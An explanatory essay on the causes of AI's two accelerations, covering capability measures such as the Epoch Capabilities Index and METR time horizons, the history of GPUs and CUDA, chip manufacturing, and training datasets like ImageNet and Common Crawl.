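# Why AI Progress Accelerated: Contingent and Necessary Causes

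## What has sped up, and what does it mean to call its causes contingent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds programs for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising faces, translating text or repairing faulty software. Most of its recent progress has come from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A neural network learns these strengths from examples, in a process called training. The network produces an answer, and a procedure compares it with the right answer and adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that would have made the network's answer better. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that have learned from text, at first by predicting the next piece of a passage.

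Training an AI system takes a great deal of calculation, which researchers call compute and measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train and its GPT-4 of 2023, very roughly, 2 × 10^25, some ten thousand times as much. Most of these operations can be done in parallel, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once and that manufacturers first sold for drawing video games. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed dataset and a score.

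AI progress has sped up twice. From about 2012, neural networks, which most researchers had neglected, began to beat rival methods, first at recognising pictures and speech and later at translation, games and writing. Then, from about 2024, systems already built from neural networks began to improve faster. A cause of the first acceleration need not be a cause of the second. Something that was in place by 2012 and has not changed since may have been necessary for both, but it cannot by itself explain why progress sped up again around 2024.

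The evidence also differs. Nobody doubts that AI has improved since 2012, though no single measure covers the whole period. The claim that progress has been faster since 2024 rests mainly on two measures, one starting in 2019 and the other in the early 2020s.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores can't rise much further, and a test hard enough for this year's models would have given those of 2022 scores of zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 when Epoch AI introduced it, into one scale. A companion index that Epoch built from mathematics questions shows the kind of statistics involved. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and sets the chance of a right answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). A computer then looks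 for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

The points have no natural unit. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and the fit determines all other values.

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that held the record score on release and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, and the headline figure is an acceleration of 90%. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take about two years and five months at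 the earlier rate and under sixteen months at the later one.

A speed-up is likely, but its size and date are uncertain because there are only seventeen data points. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend. When Epoch resampled its data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 90% of the trials on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one.

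A bent line also fits better than a straight one when the real trend is a smooth curve, and that first analysis did not test for a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including smooth ones, and scored each on how well it predicted later models. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. Whether the change was sharp or gradual matters to historians, because only a sharp break in 2024 would give them reason to look for something that happened that year.

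Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On this measure, the frontier of released models began to advance faster and kept that pace.

A forum essay, *General capability*, compares ECI points to IQ points. The step from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the spacing between scores. This is a sound objection to any exact ratio of speeds, such as "twice as fast", but it doesn't change how models rank.

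### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a more familiar unit. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then sets AI models the same tasks, several attempts each, and fits a curve to the results:

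chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time.

The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. Models usually finish much faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on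 another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of contractors who have never seen the project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

The 2025 paper estimated that the record horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend.

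| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The usual evidence for the speed-up is the contrast between 196 days and 89, which slightly understates the change because the long series includes the fast years. A different choice of tasks cut the figure since 2024 from 109 days to 89, mostly by lowering the scores of old models and raising those of new ones (GPT-5 gained 55%). The acceleration appears with either set of tasks, but its size depends on which is used. Later accounts tend to give about four months, which is close to METR's own 131 days for models since 2023. One such account is Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

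In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, an extra term that penalised steep curves. The term had flattened every curve slightly and raised the 50% point of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of one doubling, and changed older ones less (METR, 2026). The figure of 89 days predates the correction and should probably be a little longer, but the correction is small compared with the several doublings between the models of early 2024 and those of late 2025.

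The measurements have a worse problem at the top of the scale. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires failures as well as successes, and the strongest models were failing too few tasks. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or three. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the horizons of models near the top.

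Where there are few tasks, the estimated horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve, which can produce odd results. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. With no stray failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, largely because this removed a handful of research-engineering problems at which the model excels.

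The scale is also uneven in the middle. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's January 2026 table, the early versions of GPT-4 have horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Models thus crossed the easy stretch at about the time the trend appeared to steepen, so some of the steepening may come from the scale. The scale is unlikely to explain all of it, because the ECI, which does not use human time, bends at roughly the same time.

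### How general is the speed-up?

The measures that show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In its April 2026 report, Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, drawn from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier results on this measure, so it could have missed a change of pace. Still, developers have concentrated a newer kind of training, which rewards correct results, on work that a computer can check, so the gains should be largest there.

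METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tested the point more directly. The title adds that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

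Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its sample of human testers is small and unrepresentative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. In those figures, models complete much shorter tasks, and OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extended METR trend would predict. This is strong evidence against reading the horizons as a forecast of office work, but weaker evidence against the speed-up itself, because four months of data cannot show how fast the same kind of work improved before 2024.

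Progress may have sped up again more recently. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is hard to check because it draws on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, which agrees with Epoch's steady 14 points a year. The speed-up of 2024 has better support, from several measures and public models.

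### Three senses of "contingent"

The causes usually given for AI's acceleration include chips built for games, text and photographs that people posted online for one another, a line of research that most of the field had abandoned, and profits from advertising and cloud computing. Given these causes, many people call the outcome contingent. They may mean that it depended on these causes, that the causes could easily have been different, or that they arose for reasons unrelated to AI.

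An everyday case shows the difference. A walker catches the last bus home because it is two minutes late, the driver having stopped to help a stranger with a flat tyre. Without the delay, she would not have got home that evening. The delay had nothing to do with her, and it could easily not have happened, since it resulted from a single nail in the road.

Now suppose that the bus waits at that stop every evening to meet a train. She depends on the wait as much as before, and the railway timetable still has nothing to do with her, but the wait is no longer a matter of luck. Or suppose that a friend in the village, knowing she is late, tosses a coin to decide whether to ring the driver and ask him to hold the bus. The coin lands heads, the friend rings, and the driver waits. The delay is still partly luck, but it happened because of her. Or suppose that there is a free taxi beside the bus stop.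 The flat tyre is still a matter of chance and still unrelated to her, but she would have got home without it.

The most common mistake in discussions of AI is to assume that a development was lucky because its causes had unrelated origins. Game companies wanted faster chips for their own reasons, but that does not make faster chips unlikely, since the demand could have been steady and predictable. Nor does it show that AI depended on those particular chips, because that depends on whether there was an alternative.

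Here, a *contingent cause* is one that made a difference to the outcome and could easily have been absent or different. A *necessary cause* is one without which the outcome would not have happened in the period considered. A cause can be both. The flat tyre was necessary for the walker to get home that evening, because there was no taxi in sight, and contingent, because it could easily not have happened. Whether a cause had an unrelated origin is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

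That definition depends heavily on the phrase "in the period considered." Without the bus, the walker would not get home that evening, but she could walk through the night and arrive by morning. So for every proposed cause of AI's progress, we need to ask whether the outcome would have come without it, how much later, and what would have taken its place.

Whether a cause was necessary depends on how specifically the outcome is defined. Useful neural networks at some point this century have few necessary causes, but a language model as good as GPT-4 by March 2023 has a great many, some of them minor.

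Asking how much later progress would have come without a given cause gives a quantity rather than a yes or no. At 14 ECI points a year, a setback that delayed the whole curve by eighteen months would leave the frontier 21 points lower on any given date, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Two historians may agree that the same progress would have happened two years later without a particular cause, and still disagree about whether that cause mattered.

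People who lack one tool usually use the next best, so researchers without GPUs would probably have tried something else. A fair test of a cause therefore compares what happened with what would have happened with the likeliest substitute, which would have had the same effect, perhaps later or at higher cost. Once the substitute is named, historians can check whether that chip, dataset or method existed at the time. If it did, there may be records of what it cost, how well it worked and who was already using it.

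## How did chips built for video games come to train AI?

The graphics processing unit (GPU) is a good cause to test first because every computer already had its most likely substitute, the central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software. Engineers often timed the same work on both chips. Their results differ by a factor of twenty or more, and much of the argument about whether AI needed GPUs depends on that difference.

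### The arithmetic that games and neural networks share

A game stores each object in a scene as a set of corner points. To turn the object, the program multiplies the coordinates of every point by a grid of numbers called a matrix. In two dimensions, the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) turns a point through about 37 degrees. For the point (5, 10), the sums are:

0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

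0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

The point moves to (−2, 11). The sums are the same if 5 and 10 are instead the brightness of two pixels in a photograph, and each row of the matrix holds the strengths of the connections from those pixels to one unit of a neural network. The two units receive −2 and 11. Many networks replace negative totals with zero, in which case the units pass 0 and 11 to the next layer.

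Real games use a matrix with four rows and four columns to transform each point, and real networks have thousands of units in a layer. Programmers also set many points or pictures side by side to form a second matrix, so they can process them all with one matrix multiplication. Two matrices with a thousand rows and a thousand columns each hold two million numbers in total, and multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. No entry in the answer depends on any other, so a chip with enough circuits could work on them all at once. Training needs more of these multiplications, because the program also uses them to send the network's errors backwards through the layers and work out how to adjust each connection.

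CPU designers use much of the chip to finish a single sequence of instructions quickly, with circuits that predict what comes next and large stores of recently used data. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) explains that in graphics, one pixel can be late as long as the whole frame arrives on time. GPU designers can therefore fill the chip with simple arithmetic units that work on some pixels while other pixels wait for data. Nvidia's GTX 280 of 2008 had 240 such units and could read 141 gigabytes a second from its memory. Intel's Core i7-960 of 2009 had four cores, each able to do four calculations at once, and could read 32 gigabytes a second.

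### From shaders to CUDA

The games market made this arithmetic cheap. Designing a chip costs about the same whether its maker sells a thousand or ten million, and millions of players bought new cards every few years. According to a 2004 NVIDIA programming guide, the company's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra could do over 20 billion multiplications a second, against about 6 billion for a 3 GHz Pentium 4. By 2006, graphics chips costing a few hundred dollars could do more than 60 billion operations a second, according to Ian Buck's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (2006).

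Early graphics chips could do little except draw. Manufacturers began to let game programmers supply short programs, called shaders, that ran for every corner or pixel to make light and surfaces more realistic. Buck told The Next Platform that these were four to eight instructions long and ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. The chip was therefore running 240 to 480 million instructions a second, applying the same few instructions to different numbers. Dally and Keckler of Nvidia recount that scientists noticed this and began to write their own calculations as shaders.

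To do this, programmers had to present their calculations as drawing tasks. Buck's group multiplied matrices by telling the GPU to draw a triangle, but few people knew enough about both computer graphics and, say, molecular dynamics to do the same. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented Brook, a programming language that let scientists use the GPU without describing their work as graphics. Brook added a few parallel operations to the common language C, and a compiler translated them for the graphics card. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for part of the work, as did Nvidia and other companies. Dally and Hanrahan credit government-funded academic research with leading directly to GPU computing.

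Buck moved to Nvidia in 2004. He and his colleagues had found that nobody in industry wanted to learn a new language, even to gain speed, so they extended the existing ones as little as possible. Nvidia announced the result, CUDA, in 2006. A programmer who knew C could now mark a function to run as thousands of copies on the GPU. Nvidia also set up a team to write libraries of ready-made routines.

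Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was aiming at scientific computing, such as weather simulation and oil exploration, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The early users came from oil and gas, defence and research. To suit them, Nvidia added protection against errors, as well as high-precision arithmetic that neural networks have little use for.

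Investors disliked the expense of CUDA, which required a new chip architecture as well as new software. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, but that is poor evidence of what investors thought of CUDA, because the American stock market as a whole lost more than a third of its value that year. Download figures are better evidence of weak demand, since they peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Also in 2009, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had used CUDA for speech recognition, told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

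So Nvidia's persistence was contingent in the sense defined earlier, since another chief executive could easily have given up. But general computing on GPUs did not depend on Nvidia alone. According to the IEEE Computer Society, some of the Stanford researchers founded a rival company, PeakStream, with support from the chipmaker AMD, and Google bought it in 2007. Sony, Toshiba and IBM had built a parallel chip called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3. Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* traces Cell to the same line of research as stream computing on GPUs. Researchers had also run neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) mentions two such programs from 2005, which used graphics commands and gained only modestly in speed. Buck co-authored one of them. Without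 CUDA, researchers would probably have had another usable tool within a few years, perhaps with worse libraries.

### Factories, lithography and memory

Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. It sends most of its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose newest factories cost well over ten billion dollars each. Around 2020, phone chips brought in about half of TSMC's revenue. Phone makers buy chips in enormous numbers, and they want the smallest transistors early because these save battery power. Apple was selling phones with TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, the A100, used the same generation of manufacturing. Many chips made with a new process are defective at first, and fewer are as the manufacturer gains experience, so phone buyers paid for much of that early learning.

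Markets other than phones could also have funded advances in chip manufacturing. Intel led the world in manufacturing for decades with revenue from personal computers and servers. AI needed a very large market for fast chips of some kind. That requirement is harder to avoid than the need for GPUs, because almost any replacement for the GPU would have been made in the same factories.

The smallest transistors eventually required light with a shorter wavelength. A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting its pattern onto silicon, and for years the most advanced machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and making them work in a factory took decades of research, with investment from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Chipmakers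 began using them for large-scale production around 2019, again largely for phones. That is too late to explain the rise of neural networks after 2012, and even the A100 was made without them. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 did depend on them, so extreme ultraviolet lithography is a possible cause of only the later acceleration.

Memory moved from games to AI more directly. Arithmetic units sit idle when numbers reach them too slowly. To supply data faster, AMD and the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix developed high-bandwidth memory for graphics. They stacked memory chips beside the processor and linked the stacks to it with thousands of short connections. AMD first sold this memory in 2015, in gaming cards that could transfer 512 gigabytes a second. Nvidia used a newer version in a data-centre chip the next year, and most leading AI chips since then have used high-bandwidth memory.

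### How much faster were GPUs?

The people who trained neural networks reported the largest gains. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) ran the same training on a GTX 280 GPU and on the two-core CPU in the same computer. The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster, with the largest speedups on the largest networks. On a network with 45 million connections, the GPU processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. The GPU was only about ten times faster on another kind of network, which needed many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

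Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, thought that training on large sets of detailed pictures took too much computation for ordinary CPUs. A year later, Cireşan and colleagues reported a 40-fold speedup from using a graphics card. Their best network misclassified 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, a record at the time, after 114.5 hours of training on the card. At a fortieth of the speed, training would have taken about six months.

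Lee and colleagues at Intel suspected that the CPU programs in such comparisons were badly written. They ran 14 standard calculations on both kinds of chip, using well-tuned programs for each. The GPU, a GTX 280, was on average 2.5 times faster than the CPU, a Core i7-960, but it was slower on two of the 14. Its advantage was a little larger than average on the calculations most relevant to neural networks. It was 3.9 times faster on matrix multiplication, at 364 billion operations a second against 94 billion, and 2.8 times faster on convolution, the sliding filter central to many picture-recognition networks. The Intel team wrote that many earlier studies had compared tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU ones, and that some had used a laptop CPU.

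Intel had an interest in the result, and Nvidia objected. According to Computerworld's *battle lines drawn over parallel processing*, Nvidia complained that Intel had not published its code and pointed to ten customers who had recorded gains of 100 times or more. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) noted that the graphics card was more than a year older than the CPU, which put the GPU at a disadvantage. But Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data to and from the card, which favored the GPU.

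The chips' specifications support the lower end of the range. In theory, the GTX 280 could do at most 933 billion operations a second and the four-core i7 about 102 billion. Two such cores could do about 51 billion, roughly an eighteenth of the card's rate. Raina and colleagues used a well-tuned library on the CPU, but a 72-fold gain over two cores is still far more than the difference in arithmetic speed can explain. The rest must come from other factors, such as how fully each program used its chip or the GPU's special circuits for exponentials.

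Cireşan and colleagues knew that CPU instructions for doing four sums at once could make their program up to four times faster, but they dismissed this as not enough. If their CPU program did not use those instructions, as their discussion implies, a full fourfold gain would have cut the GPU's speed advantage from 40 times to 10 times. Also making perfect use of all four cores in their computer would have cut it to 2.5 times. No real program would have reached both limits, because their method adjusted the network's connections after every picture, which makes the work hard to divide and leaves the CPU waiting for memory. But researchers without a GPU would have had a strong reason to get as close to those limits as they could.

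### A thousand machines and three machines

Researchers could also have used many CPUs at once, as Google did. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. It learned from 10 million unlabeled frames of YouTube videos. After training, one of its units could detect faces in test pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

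The hard part was communication between machines. The team split each copy of the network across 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on its own share of the frames. The copies sent their adjustments to shared servers and collected updated values without waiting for one another, so one slow machine would not hold up the rest. Each unit took input from only a small patch of the picture, which reduced the traffic between machines.

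Two years later, a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the Google network, repeated part of that work on three machines with four gaming cards each. Coates, Huval and colleagues report in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) that training their network of 1.8 billion connections took a couple of days. The unit that was best at recognising faces scored 88.2% on a similar test. With 16 machines, they trained a network of 11.2 billion connections in about three days, though its best units were slightly worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats.

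Twelve graphics cards had done a job comparable to that of 16,000 cores, or more than 1,300 cores per card, but a card was not 1,300 times as fast as a core. Even if Google's cores had only half the peak rate of those in the i7, the whole cluster could in theory do about 200 trillion operations a second, compared with about 12 trillion for the twelve cards. Most of the cluster's capacity must have gone to waste, probably because its many machines spent so much time waiting for data. The two groups also trained their networks differently, with Google training all the layers together and Stanford training one stack of layers at a time.

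Part of Stanford's advantage came from its faster network. Copying a gigabyte of connection strengths to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, far longer than the GPU's calculations for a picture, so Coates and colleagues bought Infiniband, a much faster kind of network used in supercomputing. Infiniband would have improved the performance of a CPU cluster too. The GPUs were also hard to use. The group's first program reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion, and they had to change the design of the neural network to get most of the remaining speed.

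GPUs were therefore not necessary for training a billion-connection network in 2011. They mattered more because they made training large networks affordable for more people. Coates and colleagues considered 16,000 cores beyond the reach of most researchers, but AlexNet, the image-recognition network that changed many researchers' minds in 2012, needed only two gaming cards.

### How long would the delay have been?

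A rough estimate of the delay needs only two numbers, the speed lost without GPUs (F) and the time that ordinary processors take to double in value for money (T, in years):

delay = T × log₂ F

If processors double in value every two years, a 2.5-fold loss would delay work by about 2.6 years, and a 50-fold loss by about 11 years. Work done in late 2012 would have had to wait until 2015 in the first case and early 2024 in the second.

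| Speed lost without GPUs | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Intel's average) | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3.9 times (Intel's matrix multiplication) | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 50 times (typical of the larger claims) | 8.5 years | 11.3 years | 16.9 years |

Doubling every 1.5 years amounts to a hundredfold gain per decade, the low end of the range that Cireşan and colleagues gave for computing power per euro. A doubling time of three years may be closer to what CPUs alone would have delivered, since Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that power limits were already constraining the speed of a single core. The choice of F matters more than that of T. Matrix multiplication dominates neural network training, so its row is the best guide to what well-tuned programs would have lost around 2010.

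These are delays in reaching a given amount of compute at a given price, and anyone in a hurry could have paid more, as Google did with its 1,000 machines. Paying four times as much is an annoyance for an experiment that costs a few thousand dollars but a serious obstacle for a training run that costs tens of millions, so the lack of GPUs would have hurt more as models grew. The gap between the chips also widened after 2017, when Nvidia began to build in circuits for multiplying matrices because neural networks had become a large market. Without GPUs, the same demand would have led chipmakers to add similar circuits to some other chip.

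Intel had a possible substitute for the GPU. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* was partly a set of recommendations for building better parallel processors, and Intel later sold some. *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (2017) describes training on one of them, which had 68 or 72 cores and performed 6 trillion operations a second, three times as many as its predecessor. But the product line was not fully independent of video games, because it grew out of Larrabee, a graphics chip that Intel had intended for games and then abandoned.

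Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks rather than adapting a graphics chip. In 2013 the company's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, running the speech recognition networks on CPUs would force Google to double its data centres. A team designed the chip and had it working in the data centres about fifteen months after starting. The first TPU, in use from 2015, was built around a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. Numbers passed from each multiplier to its neighbour, so the chip could use each number many times without fetching it from memory again. This version could only run networks that Google had already trained on other hardware, but the second, in 2017, could also train them.

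On that evidence, a company as rich as Google would probably have lost no more than about five years, and less in the early 2010s if it had been willing to pay for larger clusters. This assumes Google would still have wanted a TPU. It commissioned the chip because neural networks had become good at recognising speech, which Hinton's group had helped to show using GPUs. Google's own work on CPU clusters might have persuaded it anyway. Universities had no clusters of that size, and the 11-year figure may be more accurate for a small group with an unfashionable idea, a few thousand dollars and no engineers to tune its programs. Researchers also choose designs that run well on the chips they have, as they later did with the transformer, so with only CPUs they might have developed different networks, and developed them later.

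## Where did the training data and the shared tests come from?

Training requires examples as well as fast chips. For picture recognition, somebody must collect photographs and label each one with what it shows. By the mid-2000s the web held an enormous number of photographs, but few of them had reliable labels.

### ImageNet

Before Fei-Fei Li became a computer science professor at Princeton in January 2007, she had built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 labelled pictures that she checked herself over a few months. Her programs did better when they trained on it, and other researchers began using it to compare theirs. According to Understanding AI, she then became obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and set out to collect pictures of every kind.

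Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database of about 140,000 words. Psychologists at Princeton had started it in the 1980s to study how people organise words in memory. It links each noun to a more general one, such as "dalmatian" to "dog" and "dog" to "mammal". Li dropped the verbs, the adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left nearly 22,000 categories.

Li's team found candidate pictures with Google's image search. People had posted them to share their holidays, sell goods or illustrate articles. The search engine often matched pictures to the wrong word, so a person had to check every one. Li planned to hire undergraduates for this, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years.

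Amazon Mechanical Turk cut that to two. Amazon had opened this online marketplace in 2005 for small jobs that computers did badly, such as spotting duplicate product pages, and people in many countries did them for a few cents each. Li's team paid three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, adds that the marketplace let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some of them have since said they regret.

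ImageNet impressed few people at first. A mentor had told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and many researchers doubted that the programs of the day could use so many pictures. At a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster session rather than a talk. Li turned it into a yearly contest to attract interest. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011. The winners in both years improved only slightly on earlier work, but in 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin.

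The contest used 1,000 categories and 1.4 million pictures, a tenth of the collection. If the estimate of 18 years was for all 14 million pictures, undergraduates could have labelled the contest's share in about two years. Mechanical Turk was therefore necessary for ImageNet at its full size, but probably not for a dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do.

Other researchers were combining the same ingredients. In 2008 a group at MIT published Tiny Images, nearly 80 million thumbnails it had gathered by entering the nouns in WordNet into search engines. Nobody had checked the labels, but researchers in Toronto soon paid students to check some of them, which produced CIFAR-10, a popular set of 60,000 small pictures. If Li had not built her collection, another large labelled one would probably have appeared within a few years. But it is hard to see how any university could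 have afforded one without photographs online and a search engine to find them.

### Text and code

Language models don't need labellers because they learn by predicting the next word, which is already in the text. Koch and Peterson credit Tomas Mikolov's group at Google with showing in 2013 how much a network could learn this way from "all of Google Books", but the group reported training on about six billion words of Google News. The amount of text researchers could obtain, rather than the cost of labelling, was now the limit.

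Much of that text came from Common Crawl, a small non-profit organisation. Its program downloads web pages, follows their links, and saves the results for anyone to use. Stefan Baack of Mozilla, posting as tootbaack, explains that its founders wanted in 2007 to give everyone the kind of data that only companies like Google had, and that supplying AI developers was never the main goal. According to *Financing Common Crawl*, the organisation was distributing data through Amazon's cloud service by October 2011. By 2024 the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, or 9.5 million gigabytes. The organisation's main crawl engineer told Baack that this is still a very small part of the web (*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, 2024).

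OpenAI decided against using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for GPT-2 in 2019 because most web pages make poor reading, with lists of products, menus and garbled text. Instead, it took links from Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote on one another's posts, and kept only those in posts with a score of at least three. This produced about eight million pages that somebody had found interesting. Reddit's users had voted to decide what other users would see, and their votes gave OpenAI a free way to filter pages for quality.

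For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl with a better filter. It trained a small program to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples, which were books, Wikipedia articles and pages linked on Reddit. It then kept the parts of Common Crawl that most resembled the good examples. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

| Source | Who made it, and why | Share of GPT-3's training text |
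|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | A non-profit, to open web data to everyone | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Website owners, for their readers; Reddit users chose the links | 22% |
| Two collections of books | Authors and publishers, for readers | 16% |
| English Wikipedia | Volunteers, to write a free encyclopedia | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They aren't proportional to the sizes of the collections, because OpenAI sampled more often from text it thought was better. It trained the model on Wikipedia about three times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

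Wikipedia, which began in 2001, suited researchers because its licence allows reuse and its operators offer the whole encyclopedia as a download. Google trained BERT, its 2018 language model, on 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 800 million words from books. The books came from BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 free novels by unpublished authors. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had assembled it in 2015 to match scenes in books with scenes in films. OpenAI had used the same collection for its first GPT model, partly because novels contain long connected passages. The company did not say which books it used for GPT-3.

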